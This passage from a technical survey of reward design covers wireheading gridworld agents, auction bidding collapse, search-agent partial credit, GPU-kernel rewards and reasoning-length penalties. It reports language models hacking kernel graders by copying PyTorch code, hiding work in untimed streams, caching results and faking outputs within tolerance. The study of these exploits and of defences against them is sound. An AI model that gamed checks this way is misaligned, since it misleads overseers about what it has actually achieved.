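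In some runs, Metoyer also gave the agent a button that resets all three needs to zero. Researchers call this kind of tampering with one's own reward signal "wireheading." A press on the first step gives the agent the full 0.75. Later presses only recover the points lost as the needs grew. At g = 1/160, for example, each need rises from 0 to 0.1 over 16 steps and the agent loses 0.03 points, which a press then returns.

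An attempt that doesn't solve the task therefore earns at most 0.75, with or without the button. To see what solving earns, Metoyer took 200 layouts of each game, found the shortest solution to each and added up its rewards. With the button available, the best solution tried earned at least 1.46 on every layout after discounting, and it included one or two presses. Solutions without the button also earned more than 0.75 on every layout, although at the fastest growth rate some had to drop the key and pick it up again once to do so. Metoyer made this check after the experiments, and it assumes the whole layout is visible, whereas the agent saw only a small area in front of it.

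### What the agents learned

Metoyer trained the agents with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common policy gradient method that uses a second network to predict its baseline. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of its attempts over the last tenth of training. In some runs, Metoyer normalized the advantages, rescaling them within each batch much as GRPO does within a group.

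| Task | Growth of needs per step | Advantages normalized | Solved without button | Solved with button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | yes | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | no | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | yes | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | no | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | yes | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

In DoorKey, the button cut the number of solved runs from 71 of 80 to 2 of 80. Agents with the button collected 93–96% of the cap, for a total of about 0.7, less than half of what the best solutions earned. They usually picked up the key but opened the door in only about one attempt in six.

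The agents' behaviour stayed close to random, so they had not learned to press the button all the time. At the slower growth rate, they pressed it less often than an agent choosing evenly among its seven actions would. Metoyer's explanation, which the experiments did not test, is that near-random behaviour already earns almost all the reward the cap allows. An agent that presses about every seventh step never lets its needs grow far. It can then learn little from the shaping reward except when to press, and the frequent small rewards obscure the rare reward for reaching the goal.

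The training logs fit this account. All but one of the 80 DoorKey runs with the button reached the goal at least once, typically within the first 30,000 of two million steps. Of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 had partly learned the task before losing it. The other 70 seem to have found the goal by chance and never learned from it.

The reward for relieving needs helped until the button was added. With normalized advantages, PPO solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs on the task reward alone, in all 20 with the slower-growing needs added, and in 1 with both the needs and the button. In KeyCorridor, the agents succeeded in all 20 runs on the task reward alone and in none with the needs and the button.

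A large enough penalty for pressing the button fixed the problem. In DoorKey, a penalty of 0.01 per press raised the number of solved runs only from 1 to 3 of 20, but a penalty of 0.1 raised it to all 20. An agent acting at random presses the button about 91 times in 640 steps, so it loses about 0.9 points with the smaller penalty and 9 with the larger one. Learning was still slower with the 0.1 penalty than without a button, and Metoyer tried no penalties between 0.01 and 0.1.

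### Dropping the key and picking it up again

Some DoorKey agents without the button also failed. When their needs grew quickly, they kept dropping the key and picking it up again, because every pick-up relieved a need. At g = 1/60, 4 of 20 runs ended this way, and at g = 1/30, 18 of 20 did.

This behavior looks like that of the StarCraft agents that let enemy shields recharge, but those agents gained points from every cycle. The key-droppers lost points because their other two needs rose almost to the maximum. At g = 1/20, they averaged −0.94 after discounting, while the best solution on each of the same layouts earned at least 0.97.

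Metoyer also tried an uncapped reward that gave a fixed bonus for every pick-up. All 20 runs farmed it, with about 297 pick-ups and 77 points per attempt, far more than solving the task could earn. The agents were thus learning what this reward favoured, whereas nearly the same behaviour under the capped reward was a failure of learning. Turning off normalization stopped the farming of the capped reward, but it would not fix the uncapped one, which all 20 runs farmed with normalization off.

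Metoyer wrote down predictions before each main round of training, and 9 of the 23 hypotheses failed:

- At a cost of 0.1 per press, the agents were supposed to keep pressing and solve only 3 of 20 runs. They solved all 20.
- Key-dropping was supposed to spread to KeyCorridor, with 12 of 20 runs affected at the fastest growth rate. None ended that way, though many agents did it for a while early in training.
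- Growing needs were supposed to speed up learning by creating urgency. Agents whose needs did not grow first solved the task slightly sooner.
- A formula for how tempting the repeated pick-ups should be did not predict how often agents farmed them.

These misses make the explanation of the main result less certain. Metoyer also used only one learner and never varied its entropy bonus, the extra reward for random behaviour. Since the failed policies were nearly random, a smaller bonus might have changed the outcome.

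### An auction with an edge at 5

Some thresholds are part of the task itself. In the auctions of Kumar and colleagues, a bid either wins or loses. Their simulated advertiser enters five auctions in a row against a rival who always bids 5. Each win adds 10 to the payout at the end, but the advertiser pays its own bid immediately. The best plan, which is also what a designer would want, is to bid just above 5 every time, for a total of nearly 25.

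The policy draws its bids from a bell curve, which in the main experiments starts with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.5. At that mean, the advertiser wins every auction and roughly breaks even. A bid of 9 would earn 1 point and a bid of 7 would earn 3, so training moves the curve down. In plain REINFORCE, the return multiplies the update, so updates tend to get larger as the bids become more profitable and the curve approaches the edge.

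Suppose one update goes too far and leaves the curve centred on 3. A winning bid is now four standard deviations above the mean, and the policy makes one about 3 times in 100,000. Each update uses 250 bids, so a win turns up about once in 126 updates. When every bid loses, every return is zero, so the update is zero and the policy does not change. Although an advertiser that bids too high still learns from its results, one that bids too low has almost nothing to learn from. Kumar and colleagues call this zero collapse.

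Subtracting a baseline helps only while the policy still wins sometimes, because losing bids then score below the baseline and the update makes them less likely. Once nearly all bids lose, subtracting the baseline no longer gives the update a consistent direction.

Kumar and colleagues tested REINFORCE with and without a baseline, and an actor-critic method. In the actor-critic method, a second network, the critic, predicts future rewards, and the policy learns from these predictions instead of waiting for the full return. They ran each method three times at each learning rate, which scales the updates.

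Two repairs targeted the overshoot. One limits how far a single update can change the network's parameters. The other replaces ReLU, the function that turns the network's output into a bid, with softplus. ReLU gives 0 for any negative input, so small changes to a negative input have no effect, whereas softplus flattens out gradually.

| Repair | REINFORCE runs that collapsed | Actor-critic runs that collapsed |
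|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 18 | 6 of 9 |
| Limit on update size | 0 of 18 | 2 of 9 |
| Smooth output function | 0 of 18 | 0 of 9 |
| Both | 0 of 18 | 5 of 9 |

Without repairs, the 8 REINFORCE runs that did not collapse never reached a good reward in the first place. With a smooth output function, 6 of the 9 actor-critic runs barely learned, and actor-critic with this function did collapse in a longer test with higher learning rates. The runs in the last row used larger updates than those in the second, so they don't show that combining the repairs does harm. The result for REINFORCE is clearer, since all 18 runs with the limit on update size finished with an average reward of at least 5.

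The starting bids mattered too. When Kumar and colleagues used an ordinary random initialization, without placing the bids above 5, 17 of 18 REINFORCE runs earned nothing throughout. A designer can avoid this without knowing the exact threshold, because starting near the price at which winning breaks even is enough to get useful feedback.

The actor-critic method had a further problem because its critic could undervalue future rewards. Kumar and colleagues examined one run shortly before it collapsed, with two auctions left and one already won. Losing the next auction was worth about 10 points, the payout for the earlier win. Winning it with a bid just above 5 was worth about 15, because it added 10 to the payout and cost 5. The critic valued the future at almost nothing, so it estimated losing at about 0 and winning at about −5. These estimates pushed the policy's bids below the threshold,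 and smaller updates would only have slowed that change. This is a single snapshot, but it suggests why limiting the updates worked better for REINFORCE, which learns from actual returns.

### The price of partial credit

A pass/fail reward can also be flat, leaving a language model with nothing to learn from. Verma trained a 32-billion-parameter model on hard competition mathematics, with eight attempts per problem and a reward of 1 or 0. On about 70% of the training steps, every attempt failed and the model learned nothing. Verma almost stopped the run before noticing that the average reward on the other steps was 0.48. Length limits can also produce groups of attempts that all score 0.

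The usual remedy is to give partial credit for near misses. Verma at first rewarded a search agent only for a correct final answer, and the agent stopped improving below the level of a smaller published agent. Verma then switched to F1, which measures word overlap, so that two imperfect answers could score differently. But F1 also gives credit to some wrong answers. If the correct answer is "Marie Curie", the answer "Pierre Curie" has one of its two words right and gets 0.5.

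The F1 reward still provided a training signal, but the agent often answered from memory instead of searching. Verma therefore added the rewards for citing evidence and the penalties for wasteful searching described earlier. With the summed reward, exact matches fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

One chapter of the book attributes the fall to partial credit, but the detailed account of the run shows that the agent was training on the whole sum. The fall is therefore better evidence against adding independent terms than against F1. Its size is also uncertain. Early in the project, Verma tested the agent on only about 36 questions per dataset. If the two percentages come from six such sets, the fall is about 1.7 standard errors, which could be due to chance.

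It is unclear whether the reward or the learner caused the failure. The sum gives its highest score to a correct, well-supported answer found with little searching, which is what Verma wanted. But a small model can't always find the correct answer, and some questions take two or three searches. By step 1000, the agent was making about one search per question. Suppose a second search incurs a penalty of 0.1 and raises the expected F1 from 0.30 to 0.38. Skipping that search then earns more, so the reward has a bad optimum given what this model can do.

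The gate on correctness changes that calculation by reducing the other terms to about 23% of their value at an F1 of 0.38. The second search now loses at most 0.03 and still gains 0.08, so it is worth making.

Because the gate depends on F1, "Pierre Curie" opens it as far as a half-correct answer does. The gate also cancels the penalties on a completely wrong answer, so an agent that has no chance of answering correctly loses nothing by searching wastefully. And if the penalties can add up to more than about 1.4, a perfect answer can score below a wrong one. For longer tasks, such as filling in web forms, Verma recommends keeping the penalties for malformed, unsafe and repeated actions outside the gate, so that they apply even when the attempt fails.

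Verma also tried normalizing each term separately before adding them, much as *GDPO* proposes, and got worse results than with the gate. Verma's explanation is that this puts all the terms on the same scale, so answering correctly counts for no more than avoiding repeated searches. Giving correctness a larger weight after normalization might restore its priority.

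## Rewards for correct and fast GPU code

A GPU kernel is a small program that carries out one step of a computation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor. Faster kernels make AI models cheaper to run, but few engineers can write them well, so several groups have trained language models to write them. The model gets code written in PyTorch, a standard library for building AI models, and rewrites it as a kernel in a language such as CUDA, HIP or Triton. A grader compiles the kernel, runs it and the original on the same random inputs, checks that the outputs agree within a small tolerance, and times both. The speed-up s is the original's running time divided by the kernel's.

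Correctness usually gates the reward for speed, because a fast kernel that computes the wrong thing is worthless. The four designs below share this gate but differ in how they reward speed and partial success. All four groups drew on KernelBench, a 2025 benchmark with 250 tasks: 100 single operations, 100 sequences of operations and 50 whole models.

### Copied code and cheap operations

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, used a simple sum:

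score = 0.3 + s for a correct kernel, 0 for any other

A copy of the PyTorch code earns 1.3 under this formula because it is correct and as fast as the original, while a correct, newly written kernel that runs at half that speed earns 0.8. In early experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model often called the PyTorch operation instead of writing a kernel. Sometimes it wrote a faulty kernel and added code to fall back on PyTorch if the kernel failed.

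GRPO's normalization made this worse. Suppose 15 of 16 attempts at a task fail and the sixteenth is a copy. The group's mean is 0.08 and its standard deviation 0.31, so the copy's advantage is (1.3 − 0.08) / 0.31 = 3.9. If half the group had earned 1.3, each of those attempts would have had an advantage of 1. A lone success among n attempts has an advantage of √(n − 1) whatever its reward, so lowering the reward for a copy to 0.1 would not weaken the update. An equally rare honest success gets the same boost, which is useful, but when a model is too weak to write a correct kernel, only copies get it.

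Baronio and colleagues switched to a stronger model with 32 billion parameters and gave zero to any answer that contained ready-made PyTorch operations or a fallback. Before they tightened these checks, the stronger model had exploited the reward in a subtler way. On sequences of operations, it wrote kernels for the fast steps and left the slow one, typically a convolution, to PyTorch. If the convolution takes 95% of the running time, even infinitely fast kernels for the rest give a speed-up of only 1.05, but the answer still gets a reward of 1.35 at little risk. The 2026 paper *Dr. Kernel* calls this "lazy optimization" and counters it with rewards based on profiling, which measures where a program spends its time. Stronger models still try such shortcuts. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six types of exploit, including a custom kernel that only copies the result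 of the PyTorch operation.

Baronio and colleagues chose the correctness weight of 0.3 by trial and error. With a weight of 1, the model optimized for correctness at the expense of speed, and the reward levelled off and then fell. With a weight of 0, the reward also levelled off. When they also tried rewarding kernels for merely compiling, the model produced kernels that compiled but gave wrong results.

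### Faked timings and clipped rewards

*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the speed-up itself as the reward. The first results showed an 18-fold overall speed-up, but 82 of the 250 programs had moved work into extra streams, separate queues of GPU work that the timer did not measure. Other programs reduced the size of the problem they were given. Some returned an empty placeholder that did its computation only when the correctness check read it, after the timer had stopped. Others stored old results and returned them when a new input had the same memory address. The correctness check should have caught this, but in a few cases the old result was close enough to pass.

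Li and colleagues fixed the timer and added checks on the output. To catch exploits they had not foreseen, they had a second language model inspect the code whenever the reward jumped, and gave it the three most similar known exploits as examples. This inspection has a threshold of its own, so an exploit that raises the reward only modestly may never trigger it.

They also smoothed the rewards:

smoothed reward = clip((r − μ) / σ, −1.5, 1.5)

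where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards. They chose 1.5 because they considered a speed-up of 1.5 already significant, but the limit in this formula counts standard deviations. With a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, it takes effect at a speed-up of 1.95.

GRPO then normalizes the smoothed rewards again within each group, which undoes much of the clipping. For example, a group might contain four attempts with speed-ups of 1, 1.2, 1.4 and a fake 18, with the same μ and σ.

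| Speed-up | Advantage without smoothing | Advantage with smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.60 | −1.09 |
| 1.2 | −0.58 | −0.53 |
| 1.4 | −0.55 | 0.04 |
| 18 (fake) | 1.73 | 1.59 |

Smoothing makes the honest attempts distinguishable again, so the model can learn from their differences. However, it barely reduces the incentive to fake, and would not have reduced it at all if the three honest attempts had tied.

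### Milestones against raw speed-up

In *CUDA Agent*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) replaced the raw speed-up with a stepped reward. A wrong kernel receives −1 and a correct one receives 1. The reward rises to 2 if the correct kernel takes at least 5% less time than ordinary PyTorch, and to 3 if it also beats torch.compile, PyTorch's automatic optimizer, by that margin. For comparison, they trained a version in which the reward was the kernel's raw speed-up over torch.compile if it was correct and −1 if it was wrong.

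| Result on KernelBench | Milestones | Raw speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 98.8% | 96.8% |
| Faster than ordinary PyTorch | 98.4% | 90.4% |
| Faster than torch.compile | 96.8% | 60.4% |
| Average speed-up over ordinary PyTorch | 2.60 | 1.70 |
| Average speed-up over torch.compile | 2.11 | 1.25 |

The averages are geometric means over correct kernels. The milestone version's lead in the share of kernels that beat torch.compile is expected, because its top reward is for almost exactly that. Its lead in average speed-up is more informative, because the other version was trained directly on speed-up.

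Dai and colleagues attribute the result to outliers and a bias towards easy tasks. One KernelBench task multiplies a diagonal matrix by another matrix. Li and colleagues found that skipping the multiplications by zero makes it 64 times faster, so the raw reward is 64. On a hard task, improving a kernel from 0.9 to 1.1 times the compiler's speed adds only 0.2 to the raw reward. With milestones, that improvement adds at least one point, and the reward for the easy task is at most 3.

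An agent that stopped at a 5% improvement would still have earned all 3 points, so the reward alone doesn't explain why the kernels ended up twice as fast as the compiler's. The agent had written instructions to keep optimizing after reaching the minimum, and many of the changes that beat a compiler, such as merging several operations into one, probably beat it by much more than 5%. The evaluation also used the fastest kernel from each attempt. Without such instructions, or where agents can easily stop just past the threshold, the same reward steps might produce worse results.

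The experiment compares a bounded, stepped reward with an unbounded ratio. A smooth reward with a ceiling, or one based on the logarithm of the speed-up, would also have limited the effect of outliers, but Dai and colleagues did not report testing either.

### A squared bonus with a cap

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AMDKernelVault*, used a smooth bonus with a ceiling to train an 8-billion-parameter model to write kernels for AMD chips. A kernel earns 0.4 for compiling and another 1.0 for being correct. A correct kernel at least as fast as the original also earns

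bonus = min(0.375 · (log₂ s)², 1.5).

The cap takes effect when (log₂ s)² = 4, which is a fourfold speed-up. Doubling the original speed earns 0.375 points, and doubling it again earns another 1.125. Any further speed-up adds nothing, so in two of the paper's worked examples, kernels with speed-ups of 5.18 and 9.13 both score 2.9.

Suppose the model can safely hand in a correct kernel with no speed-up, for 1.4 points, or attempt a faster one that still compiles if it fails, for 0.4. With a chance of success p, the attempt pays if

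p · (1.4 + bonus) + (1 − p) · 0.4 > 1.4, or p > 1 / (1 + bonus).

At a target of 1.5 times the original speed, the bonus is 0.13 and the attempt needs a success rate of about 89%. At four times the original speed, the attempt needs only 40%. The table makes the same comparison for Kevin, where a failure earns 0, and for CUDA Agent, where a failure earns −1. The CUDA Agent figures assume that torch.compile is no faster than ordinary PyTorch on the task.

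| Target speed-up | Kevin | CUDA Agent | AMDKernelVault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 72% | 50% | 89% |
| 2 | 57% | 50% | 73% |
| 4 | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| 8 | 16% | 50% | 40% |

Under CUDA Agent's milestones, every target in the table earns the same reward, so the best target is the one most likely to work. The other two rewards can make larger speedups worth attempting even when they are less likely to work, much like the gambles below a bonus in the first section. In AMDKernelVault, a rewrite that reaches 1.5 times the speed in 85% of cases scores less on average than doing nothing, while one that reaches four times the speed in 45% of cases scores more.

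The formula gives the wrong incentive for modest attempts. An engineer can keep the old kernel if a rewrite fails and lose only some time, so an 85% chance of a 1.5-fold speed-up is well worth taking.

The required success rates are somewhat lower when the model can try again. In training on Triton kernels, it had three turns per task, and each turn counted 0.6 times as much as the one before. If the model attempts a rewrite on the second turn and submits the better of its two kernels on the third, the required rates fall to 83% for a 1.5-fold speed-up and 29% for a fourfold one. For a rewrite attempted on the last turn, they are the same as in the table.

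Liu and colleagues call the cap a "conservative stability guard" against timing errors and rate the reward's sensitivity to it as low. Their sensitivity analysis is a table of verbal ratings, and it doesn't bear on the success rates required for modest speed-ups, which depend on the shape of the curve below the cap. Raising the cap wouldn't change the required success rate for speed-ups up to fourfold. Replacing the squared bonus with 0.75 · log₂ s would keep the cap in the same place and the required success rate for a fourfold speed-up at 40%, but would lower the rate for a 1.5-fold speed-up from 89% to 70%. Comparing the two curves would show whether the squaring matters in practice. Liu and colleagues say typical speed-ups in training stay well below the cap, although four of their five worked examples exceed it.

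The 0.4 for compiling can give the model something to learn from when no attempt in a group is correct. If 6% of attempts succeed, that happens in about 61% of groups of eight, and without the credit the model would learn nothing from them. Liu and colleagues rate the credit as highly important, whereas Baronio and colleagues found that rewarding compilation backfired. Normalization may explain the difference. In Kevin's training, a kernel that merely compiled, if it was the only one in its group to earn a reward, would have received the same advantage as a correct kernel in the same position. Liu and colleagues subtracted the group's mean but did not divide by the standard deviation, so in a group of eight the kernel that merely compiled gets 0.35 and a correct kernel with a fourfold speed-up gets 2.5. Neither team tested this explanation. The AMD model did not get stuck writing kernels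 that only compiled. In the Triton training, its average reward rose from about 0.19 to more than 1.0, which is more than it could have earned by compiling alone, even over three turns.

### Numerical tolerance as a threshold

Computers round when they calculate, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A grader therefore can't demand identical outputs. KernelBench accepts a value y′ in place of the correct y if

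|y′ − y| ≤ a + a · |y|,

where a is 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers and 0.01 for 16-bit numbers. Errors below this threshold cost nothing, so an optimizer can use up the entire allowance to gain speed.

For some tasks, the error tolerance is larger than the correct output values. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, examined 60 single-operation tasks and found that an output of all zeros passes 4 of them at 16-bit precision and 2 at 32-bit precision. One of the tasks it passes is softmax, which turns each row of numbers into positive shares that sum to 1. With 393,216 numbers in a row, the average share is about 0.0000025, roughly 1/4,000 of the 16-bit tolerance.

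Two kernels in their own experiments passed this way, though nobody had trained the models on the benchmark's score. One split each row into 384 pieces and applied softmax to each piece, so that each row summed to 384, and scored a speed-up of 1.74. The other filled in only 0.3% of the output and scored a speed-up of 283. Kevin's formula would give the second kernel a reward of 283.3, AMDKernelVault's would give 2.9 and CUDA Agent's would give 3. A cap limits how far one fake kernel can dominate the rewards, but the fake still gets the highest reward available.

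METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) had already dropped tasks whose outputs all lie between −0.01 and 0.01. Agarwal and colleagues instead measure the error relative to the size of the whole output, check how much of the output the kernel has written, and test known properties such as rows that sum to 1. Any one of these checks catches both fakes. However, dividing an error by a correct value close to zero makes harmless rounding look like a huge error, which led an early version of their check to reject three correct convolutions.

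Using less precise arithmetic is a more ordinary way to take advantage of the permitted error. *Omokage* (2026), a study of how agents develop kernels for scientific computing, never counts lower precision as reward hacking and only records whether the acceptance test detected the loss of accuracy. Dai and colleagues describe their agent's switch to a less precise number format as a skilful optimization. Whether such a switch counts as an optimization depends on what the task permits. A tolerance alone doesn't settle that, so a designer who needs full precision has to require it explicitly.

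A tighter tolerance would help in some cases. According to *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026), benchmarks typically set the tolerance 10 to 1,000 times larger than kernels' actual error. But normal error differs between operations and grows with matrix size, as *MKEvolve* (2026) shows, so no single tolerance suits every task. *MKEvolve* runs correct code 20 times to measure its normal error, sets a separate tolerance for each operation, and checks intermediate results as well as the final one.

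The choice of test inputs seems to matter more than the exact tolerance. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) re-examined kernels that had passed an earlier check, and 39.5% failed tests that involve no tolerance, such as checks that a kernel gives the same answer when run twice or that it works on inputs of other sizes. Including tolerance-dependent failures raised the figure to 62.1%.

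These findings make older results on KernelBench hard to interpret, and *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) predicts that re-evaluating them would change many conclusions. Even so, models have made real progress. In September 2026, Agarwal and colleagues reported that GPT-5.6 wrote correct kernels for 91% of the 56 single-operation tasks they counted. On 22 of the 56, the speed-ups survived independent checks, with a median of 1.235.

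Newer benchmarks also compare kernels with different baselines. *FastKernels* (2026) measures speed against the kernels in leading production software, a harder standard than PyTorch. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), an Nvidia benchmark, calculates the shortest time the hardware would allow for each task and awards 0.5 for matching a reference kernel and 1 for reaching that limit. Exploits are still common, and Lin, Modi and colleagues flagged 14.5% of their own AI agent's submissions for reward hacking. But the hardware limit gives the speed score a physically meaningful cap, so a kernel that appears to beat it has probably skipped some of the work, unless the limit itself is wrong. Agarwal and colleagues investigated their 283-fold speed-up only because it was physically impossible. The softmax kernel's 1.74-fold speed-up looked plausible, and they took it for their best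 result for two days.

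## Length limits and length penalties for reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. Longer working often helps on hard problems, but every token takes computing time. *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found that a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, wrote an average of 7,747 tokens per answer on five sets of mathematics problems. On the AIME, an American school competition, its wrong answers had three times as many reasoning steps as its right ones, no doubt partly because the problems were harder. A reward for correctness alone does not discourage long answers because, as *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out, a correct answer receives the same reward after 50 tokens as after 2,000.

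Training can make answers longer still. Verma describes runs in which the median length kept rising, typically between steps 100 and 200, while accuracy stayed flat. Verma attributes this to how the training program averages the update over tokens, and recommends averaging within each answer first. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, instead attributes unhealthy growth in length to averaging within each answer first, because each token in a long answer then carries less weight and the update barely discourages gibberish and repetition. Both also recommend a limit on length.

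The table shows the main ways to build length into the reward. Here ℓ is the length in tokens, and c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Rule | Reward | What happens at the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cut-off at L | c if ℓ ≤ L, otherwise 0 | One token past L, a correct answer loses everything |
| Ramp of width w before L | Correctness reward − (ℓ − L + w) / w between L − w and L | Tokens are free up to L − w, then each costs 1/w |
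| Proportional penalty | c − λℓ | No boundary: every token costs λ |
| Exact target N | c − α · (distance between ℓ and N) | An extra token earns α below N and costs α above it |
| Penalty on correct answers only | c · (1 − γℓ) | Length costs nothing if the answer is wrong |

### Zero reward past the limit

Liu, Dong and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model with a hard cut-off at 4,000 tokens and 16 attempts per problem. Early in training, all 16 attempts scored zero on about half of the problems, mostly because they ran over the limit. The model learned nothing from these problems. Its answers then shrank to about 2,000 tokens, half the limit, and stayed there.

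Dynamic sampling fixed this without changing the reward, so the problem was a failure of learning and not a bad optimum. This training procedure discards problems on which all attempts score 0 or all score 1, and draws new ones until the batch is full. With it, answers first became shorter and then gradually longer again as the model used its allowance on harder problems.

Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute the plateau at 2,000 tokens to easy problems, which the model always solved and which made up nearly 40% of the batch later in training. This can't be the whole explanation, because a group in which every attempt scores 1 has zero advantages and so doesn't favour longer or shorter answers. The remaining groups may have caused the plateau. If many of their failures were attempts that exceeded the length limit, repeated updates would have favoured shorter answers.

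The recipe has two other parts. The first subtracts each group's mean, as GRPO does, but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the group's own. GRPO magnifies a lone success, as it did with the copied GPU kernels, and dividing by the same number for every group roughly halves this effect in a group of 16. This matters when there is a cut-off, because a lone success may just be the only attempt that finished in time. Changing the divisor alone raised accuracy on the AIME by about 3 percentage points over GRPO at roughly the same length. The second part loosens the limit on how far one update can raise a token's probability. The usual limit mostly held back words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which tend to open a new line of reasoning.

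With the full *DLER* recipe, the model scored 55.6% on the 2024 AIME, against 55.4% for the original, and its answers shrank from 13,241 tokens to 3,230. But the original model had no further training, so this comparison doesn't show how the limit itself affected accuracy. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) compared training with a length limit to equally long training without one. A 4,000-token limit lowered accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 41.0% to 32.5%, but on MATH500, a set of easier problems, only from 87.2% to 86.5%. This training did not use the *DLER* recipe, which might have reduced the loss.

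### The break-even gain on a ramp

A hard cut-off can also penalize sound reasoning that simply ran out of room. *DAPO* first dealt with this by leaving cut-off attempts out of the update, which raised accuracy on the AIME from 30% to 36%. This removes the unfair penalty, but also any pressure to finish in time. *DAPO* therefore adds a ramp, called "soft overlong punishment". A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. The model can write at most 20,480 tokens, and the penalty begins 4,096 tokens before that:

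penalty = (ℓ − 16,384) / 4,096 for ℓ from 16,384 to 20,480

An answer with a chance p of being correct earns 2p − 1 on average, minus the penalty. Suppose a model on the ramp can either answer now or reason for another d tokens, which would raise its chance of being correct by g. The extra reasoning adds 2g to the expected correctness reward and d/4,096 to the penalty, so it pays if

g > d / 8,192.

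Writing another 1,024 tokens on the ramp breaks even if it raises the model's chance of being right by 12.5 percentage points. This figure doesn't depend on how likely the model already was to be right or how far along the ramp it is, as long as it finishes before the ramp ends.

| Tokens so far | Tokens after 1,024 more | Added penalty | Break-even gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 16,024 | 0 | 0 |
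| 16,000 | 17,024 | 0.16 | 7.8 points |
| 16,384 | 17,408 | 0.25 | 12.5 points |
| 19,000 | 20,024 | 0.25 | 12.5 points |
| 20,000 | Cut off at 20,480 | | No gain is enough |

The length penalty has a kink at the start of the ramp, where each additional token begins to reduce the reward. An extra 1,024 tokens of reasoning that raise the chance of success by 5 percentage points are worthwhile just before this point but not just after it.

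The total reward drops abruptly at the cut-off, even though the length penalty doesn't jump there, because an unfinished answer counts as wrong. A model that has written 20,000 tokens and has a 50% chance of being right earns −0.88 on average if it answers now, and −2 if it runs into the cut-off. If it could use the last 480 tokens and be sure of finishing, its chance of being right would have to rise by 5.9 percentage points to break even. With a one-in-five risk of being cut off, its chance of being right if it finishes would have to rise by 19.8 points.

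The ramp also applies to wrong answers, so a wrong answer of 17,408 tokens gets a reward of −1.25, while one of 16,384 tokens gets −1. In a group with only wrong answers, GRPO would turn such differences into full-sized advantages for shorter answers. *DAPO* avoids this because its version of dynamic sampling filters by correctness alone and discards any group in which every answer is wrong, even if the total rewards differ.

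*DAPO* adds its techniques one at a time and reports the result after each. The ramp raised accuracy on the AIME from 38% to 41%, and dynamic sampling, added last, raised it from 42% to 50%. The individual gains might have been different in a different order.

### Long answers with little reasoning

*Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adapted the ramp to open-ended tasks such as writing and conversation, for which a reward model scores answers from −5 to 5. Reward models often favour long answers, and checklists can too. Without a length penalty, the answers grew rapidly while the reasoning before them stayed about the same length.

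The adapted ramp penalizes answers that are much longer than the reasoning, starting at a difference of 512 tokens and reaching the maximum penalty of 2 points at 2,048. A model can avoid or reduce the penalty by shortening the answer or by padding the reasoning. Between those thresholds, adding 100 tokens of reasoning reduces the penalty by 0.13 points, regardless of their content.

With the penalty, the reasoning and the answers got longer together. Zeng and colleagues take this as a sign of more deliberate thinking, but the rule directly rewarded longer reasoning, and they compared results with and without the penalty only on length. Another of their experiments gives some reason to doubt their interpretation. When they trained a model only on open-ended tasks, with the penalty, both lengths rose sharply after about 50 steps and they stopped the run. Adding mathematics and science problems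 prevented this.

A second penalty applies to the answer's own length:

penalty = 2 · 0.00025 · ℓ for ℓ above 1,024 and up to 4,096, then 2 for anything longer

This penalty applies to the whole answer, not just the excess, so the reward drops by 0.51 points at token 1,025. The penalty reaches 2.05 at 4,096 tokens, then falls to 2 one token later and stays there. The resulting small rise in reward is harmless, but beyond that point this term no longer discourages extra length. *DAPO*'s penalty also has a flat stretch as defined, but the model can't reach it because generation stops where the ramp ends.

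### A price on every token

A proportional penalty has no thresholds, but it can make giving up the better choice. Lee and colleagues tested the reward c − 0.3 · ℓ/L, where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, ℓ is the response length, and L is the maximum length. A correct answer always scores higher than a wrong one, because it gets at least 0.7 and a wrong one gets at most 0. But a long attempt may fail and still be penalized for its length. If working to the full length gives the model a 20% chance of success, trying scores 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 on average, while an immediate wrong guess scores almost 0.

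*RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that predicts what a shopper will search for next, based on recent clicks and purchases. The developers started several runs from the same model and changed the reward step by step. The quality percentages are average scores.

| Reward | Quality | Outputs with written reasoning | Median reasoning, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 73.2% | 97.0% | 62 |
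| Quality minus a length penalty | 64.8% | 0.2% | 0 |
| Penalty only for good outputs over a fixed budget | 74.0% | 97.4% | 42 |
| Budget set separately for each prompt | 75.2% | 97.0% | 24 |
| Penalty strength adjusted during training | 75.7% | 97.6% | 20 |
| Penalty multiplies quality, with clear quality rankings protected | 78.6% | 98.5% | 14 |

Partway through training with the plain penalty, quality was 72.8% with a median of only 6 tokens of reasoning. This looked like a success, but further training removed the reasoning almost entirely. A language model acting as judge rated the wording of the final outputs above that of the quality-only run (0.81 against 0.76), but rated their fit to the shopper's behaviour much lower (0.39 against 0.76).

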